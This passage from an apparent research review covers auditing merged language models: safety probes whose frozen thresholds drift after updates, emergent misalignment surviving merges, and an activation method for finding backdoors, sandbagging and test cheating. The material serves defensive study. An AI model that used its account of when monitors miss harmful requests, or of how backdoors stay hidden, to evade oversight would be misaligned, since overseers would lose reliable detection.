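Most of the probe tests above used AUROC, which depends only on how a probe ranks texts, not on any threshold. A deployed monitor classifies each request separately, using a threshold that its operators set in advance. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that set off the alarm, and the detection rate is the share of harmful ones that do. An update can change both rates without changing the ranking.

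Developers already run monitors of this kind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that their findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini. When a probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system can stop the model from continuing its answer. They chose the threshold on validation data by weighing missed attacks against false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms for ordinary requests. They also tried using two thresholds, with a separate language model judging only the requests that scored between them. In that design, a shift in scores would also change how many requests go to the language model, which costs more to run than the probes.

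*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, studied linear probes for detecting jailbreaks about biological weapons. The best probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. The paper describes a study rather than a deployed system. The researchers compared detectors at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because ordinary AUROC is an unreliable guide to performance when false alarms have to be rare.

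### How the alarm rate can change without the ranking

In a constructed example, the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Harmful requests have mean 3 and the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless requests and 75% of the harmful ones. An update then raises every score by 1.3, so a harmless request sets off the alarm if its old score was above 1.03. The false-positive rate becomes

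$$1-\Phi(2.33-1.3)=1-\Phi(1.03)\approx 15\%$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. AUROC stays at 0.98, because adding the same number to every score leaves their order unchanged. Multiplying every score by the same positive number also preserves the order.

| Change to every score | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
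| Raised by 1.3 | 15% | 98% | 0.98 |
| Lowered by 1.3 | 0.01% | 26% | 0.98 |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 6% | 93% | 0.98 |
| Halved | almost none | 5% | 0.98 |

If the monitor's scores rise after the update, testing it only on harmful prompts makes it look better than before. If they fall, operators get fewer false alarms and may think the monitor has improved, although it now misses most attacks.

### Frozen thresholds on sixteen public updates

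In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how often this happens with real models. They trained linear probes on an older model's activations, averaged over the tokens of each prompt, and chose thresholds that flagged 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probes and thresholds to a newer model. Because 1% of 1,000 prompts is only ten, the threshold depends heavily on which prompts are sampled, so they repeated the calculation over 1,000 random splits.

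The study tested 16 updates, two of them on a second dataset, which gave 18 cells. A cell counted as damaged if the false-positive rate had at least doubled or had fallen to half or less. The first phase covered seven updates, six of which went from a base model to its chat version. The threshold flagged too much in 8 of 9 cells. The second phase covered nine updates, mostly new versions of chat models and later steps of post-training. In this phase, the threshold flagged too much in 2 of 9 cells and too little in 1.

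The table shows a selection of these updates. The false-positive rate is given as a multiple of its value before the update.

| Update | False-positive rate | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | × 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | × 6.8 | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tune | × 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
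| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | × 1.6 | 37.1% | 42.7% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, first fine-tune to preference training | × 1.05 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiple in the table is larger than the ratio of these two numbers because it is the average of each split's ratio.) A service with a million harmless requests a day would go from about 10,000 false alarms a day to about 151,000. AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in this case, the largest change in any cell. In the last row, the monitor's detection rate halved while AUROC fell by 0.0043.

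The damage was borderline in four of the ten cells where the threshold flagged too much, because the range across splits included a flag rate only twice the intended one. With a threshold set to flag 5% instead of 1%, only six of the 18 cells were damaged.

We also cannot conclude from the two phases that updates to chat models are safer than updates from base to chat, because the prompt format changed along with the kind of update. Shire and Kim used raw prompts in the first phase and mostly the chat format in the second. The position that the probe reads matters too. When they repeated the second phase with probes on the last position of the chat format, where Duan's probes also read, three updates made the monitor flag too little and none made it flag too much. They also reselected the layer for this test, which may account for part of the change.

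The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless prompts are used to measure it. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the rate rose to 1.17 times its old value on the main test prompts, but to 2.2 times on the safe but alarming-sounding prompts of XSTest. Tsatsos's transferred probes also flagged more such prompts on distilled models.

Ordinary numerical noise is much too small to explain these changes. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran three models with unchanged weights, varying only the batch size or number format. This changed 0.076% of the probes' classifications of prompts, about equally in both directions.

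### Weight averaging among the tested updates

None of the 16 updates merges the monitored model with a model trained for another purpose, and Shire and Kim don't describe any of them as a merge. But some developers routinely average weights as part of training. The technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes the chat models as averages of models from training runs with different settings. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes similar averaging during post-training for Llama 3.1.

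At least three of the updates therefore produced a model that its developer made partly by averaging, and the threshold flagged too much in all three. The false-positive rate rose by a factor of 6.8 for Gemma 2 and a little more than doubled for each of the two updates to the Llama 3.1 chat model. The OLMo 2 7B base model was also made by averaging, in its case from three training runs, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), but these tests used it as the model before the update.

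These cases are only weak evidence about merges. The averaged runs shared a recipe and a purpose, so they had fewer sources of conflict than a medical model and a coding model would. Each update also included all of post-training, so these cases don't show whether averaging added to the damage or reduced it. To find out, a researcher would have to apply the same threshold to the averaged model and to each of the runs that went into it.

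The constructed example also gives a rough estimate for merges of different parents, if the parents' effects on the score add up. Suppose the team set its threshold on the base model, and each of two parents raises every score by 1.3. An even average of the parents also raises scores by 1.3, so the monitor flags 15% of harmless requests, as it does on each parent. Task arithmetic with both task vectors at full strength raises scores by 2.6, and the monitor flags 61%. If only one parent raises scores, an even average raises them by 0.65, and the monitor flags about 5%. The merging coefficients could therefore matter as much as the choice of parents. A cross-term along the probe's direction would change these figures.

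Some parents probably shift the scores much more than others. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model with LoRA adapters and tested each adapter alone, not in a merge. After 100 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.4 times its target for the adapter trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and 10.5 times its target for the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The safety adapter moved harmless prompts towards the side that the probe counts as harmful. More training did not increase the damage, which was greatest after only 25 steps. Each dataset had only one training run, so the exact ratios may not hold up, but the difference is a reason to be particularly careful with a merge that has a safety-trained parent.

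### Checks that use harmless prompts

A team relying on AUROC would have missed nearly all of this damage. Shire and Kim built a warning rule from Duan's cut-offs for a large drop in AUROC and for an unusable probe. None of the 18 cells met either cut-off.

They also looked for a simple description of what the updates had done to the scores. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the same quantities afterwards. Their model shifts and stretches each old score $s$ to match:

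$$\tilde s=\mu_1+(s-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

In the second phase, which covered several layers per update, the formula with both shift and stretch reproduced the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cells. The shift alone did so in 73.0%. Both figures are inflated because the rate had hardly changed in many of these cells. Among the 22 cells where it had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full formula succeeded in 77% and the shift alone in 41%. The formula uses scores from after the update, so it can explain the change but not forecast it.

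The same idea leads to a check that needs no harmful prompts. The team keeps the harmless prompts on which it set the threshold $T$, runs them through the new model and computes

$$G=\frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

$G$ estimates how many times higher the false-positive rate has become. In the constructed example, the update raises $\mu$ from 0 to 1.3 and leaves $\sigma$ at 1, so $G$ is about 15. The check raises a warning if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Shire and Kim compared this check with others on 156 layer cells from the first phase, of which an average of about 103 were damaged.

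| Check | Damaged cells caught | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored harmless prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting the stored prompts that now exceed the threshold worked about as well as the formula and is easier to explain. The general Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects changes anywhere in the distribution, including many that don't affect the alarm. The 156 cells are different layers of only seven updates, so these percentages are less certain than they would be with 156 independent cells. The estimate caught only about a third of the few damaged cells on Qwen2.5.

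Comparing whole activations would not have revealed the rise in false positives. A standard similarity score between the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 base models was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer tested, even though the false-positive rate more than tripled.

### Resetting the threshold or realigning the activations

The simplest repair is to keep the probe and choose a new threshold. The team runs about 1,000 harmless prompts through the new model and sets the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. In all nine cells of the first phase, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

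Resetting the threshold does not restore the old detection rate. After Mistral was updated from base to chat, the probe's detection rate at the old threshold rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, but it also raised many more false alarms. When the threshold was reset to bring the false-positive rate back to 1%, the detection rate was 35.1%, so the probe had become slightly worse at detection.

The sample also has to be large enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 1,000 harmless prompts will typically have ten above a fixed threshold, give or take three. A sample of 5,000 will typically have 50, give or take seven, so the relative error is less than half as large.

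Realignment, Duan's method of mapping the new model's activations back towards the old model's, did much worse. Shire and Kim tried it in 27 cases, nine from each phase and nine from their own fine-tunes, and left the old threshold in place. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases when the map was fitted by penalised least squares, and in 13 when the map was limited to a rotation and a shift. AUROC stayed high throughout, but it had not needed repair.

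One possible reason is that least squares predicts average values and so tends to shrink the scatter, though Shire and Kim's tests of this explanation gave mixed results. When the false-positive rate is low, a small error in the scatter can change it by a large factor. In the constructed example, shrinking the harmless scores' standard deviation by a fifth lowers the rate from 1% to 0.2%. If the team realigns a merge's activations, it should still count the false alarms afterwards.

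They also tested using live traffic to reset the threshold. If the old threshold was above 98% of the old model's scores on a sample of requests, they set the new one above 98% of the new model's scores on the same requests. This worked when 1% of requests were harmful both before and after the update. When the share rose to 5% after the update, the new threshold was too high and detection fell to between 20% and 32%.

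### What someone with only the merge can do

The safety team has its original model, its probe and the prompts on which it set the threshold, so it can use any of these methods. A customer who has downloaded a merge usually has none of these. Even if the team gives the customer the probe and its threshold, the customer still cannot use some of the methods.

| Check or repair | What else it needs | Possible with only the merge, the probe and the threshold? |
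|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | Labelled harmful and harmless prompts; AUROC on the old model | With labelled prompts, the new AUROC but not the change |
| Counting false alarms | Harmless prompts | Yes, after collecting suitable prompts |
| Estimated change in the false-positive rate | Stored harmless prompts; their scores on the old model | No, only the new rate |
| Resetting the threshold | Harmless prompts | Yes, after collecting suitable prompts |
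| Carrying over the threshold's rank | Unlabelled requests; their scores on the old model | No |
| Realignment | The same prompts' activations in both models | No, unless the original model is also available |
| Refitting the probe | Labelled harmful and harmless prompts | Yes, after collecting labelled prompts |

The two simplest methods, counting false alarms and resetting the threshold, therefore need the least. The customer has to make sure that the prompts are harmless and resemble the requests the monitor will see. A threshold set on general chat could be wrong for a hospital or a security firm, whose harmless requests sound more alarming. Whoever supplies the model update or the stored prompts could also defeat these checks, so both must come from a source the customer trusts.

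Testing a monitor only on harmless prompts can miss damage caused by a merge. Suppose a merge leaves the harmless scores in the constructed example unchanged but lowers the average harmful score from 3 to 1.5, because only one parent had learned the feature that the probe reads. Detection falls from 75% to 20%, but the false-positive rate is still 1%, so counting false alarms would not reveal the problem, and resetting the threshold on harmless prompts would leave it unchanged. In this case, the damage does show up in AUROC, which drops from 0.98 to 0.86.

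Shire and Kim's updates hardly changed AUROC, so their results provide little evidence about this kind of failure, which the mathematics of averaging predicts for merges in particular. To detect it, the team or the customer also needs a small set of labelled harmful prompts. Out of 50 such prompts, the monitor in this example would flag about 37 before the merge and about 10 after it.

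## What an audit of the parents says about the merged model

The evidence on activations, probes and heads gives auditors reason to test a merged model even if they have examined all its parents, but little of that evidence comes from merges of several parents. Behavioural tests are simpler to run, and researchers have used them to compare such merges directly with their parents.

### Behaviours that both parents have, or only one

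*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) studies emergent behaviours, which appear during fine-tuning although nobody trained for them. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice (its trained behaviour) may also start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine, an emergent behaviour known as emergent misalignment.

The experiments use four public LoRA adapters, one for bad medical advice and one for risky financial advice on each of two chat models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each merge has two parents, either two of these adapters or one of them and a harmless adapter. Most merges use linear averaging. The second adapter's share is $\lambda$, so $\lambda=0.5$ is an even merge.

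In most runs, they first scaled the second adapter to the length of the first. A language model judged whether the answers were misaligned, and the researchers calculated how much of a behaviour was left:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{s_{\text{merge}}-s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{parent}}-s_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $s$ is the score for that behaviour, such as the share of misaligned answers. When both parents were misaligned, $s_{\text{parent}}$ was the weighted average of their scores. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained.

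| Model | Second parent | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.3$ | $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Also misaligned | 89% | 83% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Harmless | 78% | 37% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Also misaligned | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless | 77% | 19% | 1% |

When both parents were misaligned, the merged model kept most of the misalignment at every mixing ratio tested. Merging a misaligned adapter with a harmless one in equal parts removed practically all of the misalignment, although half of the misaligned adapter's weight change remained. A behaviour can therefore weaken much faster than the weight change that caused it. This would be expected if a feature has to pass a threshold before it affects the answer. Zhou and Rodolà did not measure activations, so a refitted probe might still find the misaligned feature in these merged models.

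With a harmless second parent, the emergent behaviour also faded before the trained behaviour. In the Qwen medical merge at $\lambda=0.4$, 10% of the broad misalignment remained, compared with 37% of the bad medical advice. The gap was statistically clear in 22 of 28 combinations of adapter and share, and none showed a clear gap the other way. Two other harmless adapters gave the same pattern on Llama.

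A merged model can pass a general test for misalignment and still give the bad medical advice that one parent learned. An auditor therefore also has to test the merged model in the narrow field each parent was trained on.

The merging method matters too. On Qwen at $\lambda=0.2$, linear merging kept 55% of the emergent behaviour and 70% of the trained behaviour, whereas TIES kept 26% and 50%, so a TIES merge can look safer than a linear merge of the same parents. Trimming alone probably does not explain the difference, because keeping only the largest quarter of an adapter's entries, without a second parent, preserved 74% of the emergent behaviour and 86% of the trained behaviour on Qwen. The election of signs may cause much of the extra loss.

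The second parent can also remove both the broad misalignment and the narrow harm. This happened when Zhou and Rodolà merged adapters without equalising their lengths and gave a 10% share to one strongly aligned adapter trained for retrieval.

### Abilities that neither parent has

Zhou and Rodolà's other experiment used activation oracles, which are adapters trained to answer questions about another model's activations. One parent was trained to classify activations, and the other to answer questions about a model's system prompt (its standing instructions). A joint oracle was trained on both tasks. The emergent ability was finding a secret word that another model had been trained to conceal, a task none of the oracles had been trained on.

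On Qwen3-8B, the joint oracle found the secret word in 23.7% of cases, while neither parent scored above 9.5%. The merges scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's ability to classify activations but only 53% of its ability to find secret words.

To find out why, the researchers looked for the combination of the two parents' weight changes, $\Delta W_A$ and $\Delta W_B$, that came closest to the joint oracle's:

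$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\;\lVert \Delta W_{\text{joint}}-\alpha\,\Delta W_A-\beta\,\Delta W_B\rVert^2$$

The best combination accounted for 37% of the squared length of the joint change on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B. Using separate coefficients for each part of the network raised these figures only to 40% and 33%. No weighted average of these parents can supply the remainder. Adding the remainder to the base model alone did nothing, but adding it gradually to the best combination raised the score almost linearly, from 9.7% to 23.7%.

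Zhou and Rodolà conclude that merging cannot create such an ability. Merging did not produce the joint oracle's full ability, but the best merge beat both parents by about three points, so an auditor who had tested only the parents would have slightly underestimated it.

The study covers only adapters and two kinds of emergent behaviour. A language model judged misalignment, though a human annotator agreed with it on 90% of 62 answers. The researchers conclude that an audit of one parent describes the merged model only if the other parents share the audited behaviour. Auditors can't assume this for models that different people trained separately.

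*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that parents that each pass safety tests can still produce an unsafe merge. The paper's ordinary merges were less alarming. Across three pairs of unmodified public models, the parents gave harmful answers to 1.0% to 25.0% of harmful requests, and the merged models to 1.9% to 24.0%. Refusal that both parents share therefore usually seems to survive merging, but the auditor has to check the merged model to confirm it.

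### Merges with an unsafe parent

An earlier paper, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud et al., 2024), found that popular merging methods pass on a parent's misalignment along with its expertise. This can be reconciled with Zhou and Rodolà's merges, in which harmless adapters removed misalignment, because refusing harmful requests is also a learned behaviour. A parent that lacks it can dilute it, just as a harmless parent dilutes bad advice.

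*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) gives an example of such dilution. Chat versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B were averaged with their own base models, which had no safety training, so each average contains only one task vector, at reduced strength. As the base model's share grew, the averaged models became less restrained, and their scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, fell to about the base model's level. Their scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%.

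The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model, but results from two benchmarks on two models cannot establish this for every merge. It also argues that the merge adds no new risk because the base model is already public. That argument concerns risk to the world, whereas the auditor has to decide whether a customer can safely replace a chat model with the merge.

Later methods aim to preserve safety during the merge itself. Hammoud and colleagues added synthetic safety examples to the data that guide the merge. SafeMERGE (2025) starts with a fine-tuned model and merges a layer with the matching layer of a safety-aligned model only if a cosine measure shows that it has moved away from safe behaviour. On four language models, SafeMERGE reduced harmful outputs more than other defences did, with almost no loss of task performance. Song and Zheng describe LED-Merging,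 which locates the neurons that matter for safety or for a task and keeps conflicting updates apart.

These methods show that a merge can be both useful and safe, but their developers established this by testing merged models. Song and Zheng add that a merge's safety may vary with its level of capability, so a single average safety score could hide levels at which the merge is less safe.

### Five personality traits in one model

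An auditor may also want to know how strongly a parent's tendency will show in the merged model. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards high or low levels of five personality traits, such as extraversion, then added the resulting task vectors to the original model at different strengths. They measured personality with an interview-style questionnaire scored by GPT.

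With one vector, the correlation between its strength and the measured trait was above 0.9. With five vectors at once, the average correlation fell to 0.575 for task arithmetic and 0.577 for TIES. A correlation of 0.9 accounts for about 81% of the variation, and one of 0.58 for about a third. Adding DARE raised the average to 0.646 with task arithmetic and 0.623 with TIES.

Interference between traits is probably only part of the reason. Single vectors had strengths of up to 2.0, but each vector in the merges of five had a strength of only 0.1 to 0.4, because the models followed instructions less well when the strengths summed to more than 2.0. A narrower range of strengths lowers a correlation even without interference. A fairer comparison would also limit the single vectors to 0.4.

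The choice of test mattered at least as much. When Sun and colleagues measured personality from the words the models used to describe themselves, the average correlation for task arithmetic was only 0.18. An auditor who measured a trait one way in a parent and another way in the merged model could not tell whether merging had changed it.

### Searching for hidden behaviours

Ordinary behavioural tests can miss a behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions, such as a backdoor that needs a particular trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for such behaviours in the activations. They fine-tune a trusted reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing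 but not its hidden behaviour. For a new prompt $x$, they add up the mismatch over all layers $l$:

$$s(x)=\sum_l\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Prompts near the trigger also tend to score high. One suspect's backdoor needed a user obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the benign average, high enough to give a lead to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger.

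The researchers ranked the same 518 groups of prompts for every suspect. In the table, a ranking score of 1 means the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour came first.

| Hidden behaviour | Suspects | Ranking score | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | 8 | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Deliberately poor test performance | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on graded coding tasks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
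| Political censorship | 2 | 0.22–0.30 | 0.16 |

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because only one group was relevant and the suspect's last round of training had dealt almost entirely with grading. The method may have detected the subject of the training instead of the cheating. It also has trouble with arbitrary triggers, such as a meaningless string, because no ordinary prompt comes close to them. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove a model is safe.

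None of the listed suspects is a merged model. The signal appeared during backdoor training before the backdoor worked reliably, so the method might also detect a behaviour that merging has weakened too much to show in the answers. But a merge also contains harmless specialities. The reference would not capture a medical parent's contribution from prompts that never mention medicine, so medical questions could score as high as a trigger. A first test could merge one of the known backdoored models with a clean fine-tune of the same base in several proportions, and compare the activation score with how often the backdoor still fires.

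### What model hubs record

All of this assumes that the auditor knows which models were merged. Laufer and colleagues could trace merges on Hugging Face only where the site documented the link between a model and its parents. Fewer than 30% of models there have a parent listed, so no count can reliably show what share of the site's models are merges.

Researchers who need better records have to reconstruct them. Annotators for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) looked for a model's origins in its description page, repository or paper. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) sorts 143 models from the Qwen2.5-7B family into fine-tunes, merges and "other". The "other" group includes base models and models with incomplete or missing ancestry, some of which could be unrecorded merges.

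A merge's parents may themselves be merges, so gaps in the record of parents compound over generations. If each model's documentation had an independent 30% chance of listing its parents, fewer than 3% of two-parent merges would have a complete record for the merge and both its parents. The true figure could well be higher, since models trained from scratch have no parents to list. Even so, an auditor who tests every listed parent may miss others that were never listed.

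### Whether EU rules reach a merge

According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to produce, among other things, technical documentation, information for developers who build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

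Someone who merges other people's models may count as a provider, depending on how much the merge changes them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

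Most merges fall far below the one-third threshold. The guidelines approximate training compute as six operations per weight per training token. A model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens took about $7.2\times10^{23}$ operations, and a third of that is $2.4\times10^{23}$. Fine-tuning a second parent on 100 million tokens takes about $4.8\times10^{18}$ operations, 50,000 times less than the threshold, and the merge itself involves no training.

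The guidelines' rule for estimating a merged model's cumulative compute could lead to a different answer, because it requires a provider to include the compute that trained the combined weights. If this rule also applied to the one-third test, and if the second parent's compute included the training of its base model, almost any merge would exceed the threshold. But that would count the shared base twice and contradict the Commission's aim of exempting most modifications. The more natural reading is that an ordinary merge of fine-tunes falls outside the rules, while a merge of two separately pre-trained models might fall within them.

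The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a particular merge had changed a model significantly. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also says there that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

Compute is a poor measure of what merging does, as the collapse of Lee and colleagues' Japanese and medical merge showed. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) discusses proposals based on the kind of intervention or on the model's behaviour. A behavioural criterion would suit merges better, but applying it would require testing the merge.

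The rules also depend on who does the merging. If the original provider merges its own versions, the guidelines treat the result as the same model and require the provider to keep its documentation up to date. If someone else publishes the same merge, probably nobody has to update the documentation. Even if that person did count as a provider, they could avoid the documentation duties by releasing the merge under a free and open licence, unless the model posed a systemic risk.

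A customer who builds a merge into a high-risk system, such as certain medical products, may face separate obligations. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that the provider of such a system must declare the system's accuracy, and that a third party who substantially modifies the system becomes its provider. These accuracy rules apply from December 2027 at the earliest. For now, most re-testing of merges will happen only if the safety team or its customer decides to do it.

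### What to test again, and in what order

Some findings about the parents are good enough to plan with until the team has tested the merge.

| Finding about the parents | Use for the merged model |
|---|---|
| All parents show the same behaviour | Assume that it persists, then confirm with a short test |
| The base model had a feature and the parents changed little | Assume that the information can still be decoded; check the old tool |
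| A probe ranks harmful texts well in every parent | Use it provisionally, after trying it on labelled texts |
| Only one parent shows a behaviour | Measure again |
| No parent shows a harmful behaviour | Measure again |
| A monitor has a suitable alarm threshold | Measure again |
| A feature has a certain label, or a head a certain role | Measure again before relying on it |

The order below puts first the checks that could make later ones unnecessary.

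1. Identify the parents, the merging method and each parent's share. If the file turns out to be a single adapter folded into its base, an audit of the base with that adapter attached still applies, apart from rounding. If a parent is missing from the record, "no parent does this" is no longer a finding.
2. Run a short test of general ability, both in plain text and in the customer's prompt format, because a template can hide interference. If the merge has collapsed, there is little point in auditing it further.
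3. Test harmful and harmless requests, starting with each parent's special field and then moving to general ones. Include any skill on which safety depends, since a merge can keep refusing jailbreaks after it has lost the ability to grade harm. Save the activations.
4. Run the monitor on the saved activations and count false alarms and missed harmful requests at the old threshold. Reset the threshold or refit the probe if necessary.
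5. Search for hidden behaviours, especially if a parent comes from an unknown source. Treat the result as a lead, because nobody has validated the method on merges.
6. Re-examine individual features and heads last, and only those that the safety case relies on. This takes the most expert time and has the least reliable methods.

The first four steps need not take much compute. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* reports that a full audit of its own retrained fine-tunes takes minutes to hours of compute, and that access to the models is a bigger obstacle. Access also matters for merges, because tracing a failure to a parent requires the separate task vectors. If the merge fails a test in step 3, the team can run the same prompts on the base with each task vector added alone, at its strength in the merge. If one of these models also fails, the parent that supplied its task vector is the likely source.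 If none does, the failure comes from the combination, and no audit of the parents would have found it.
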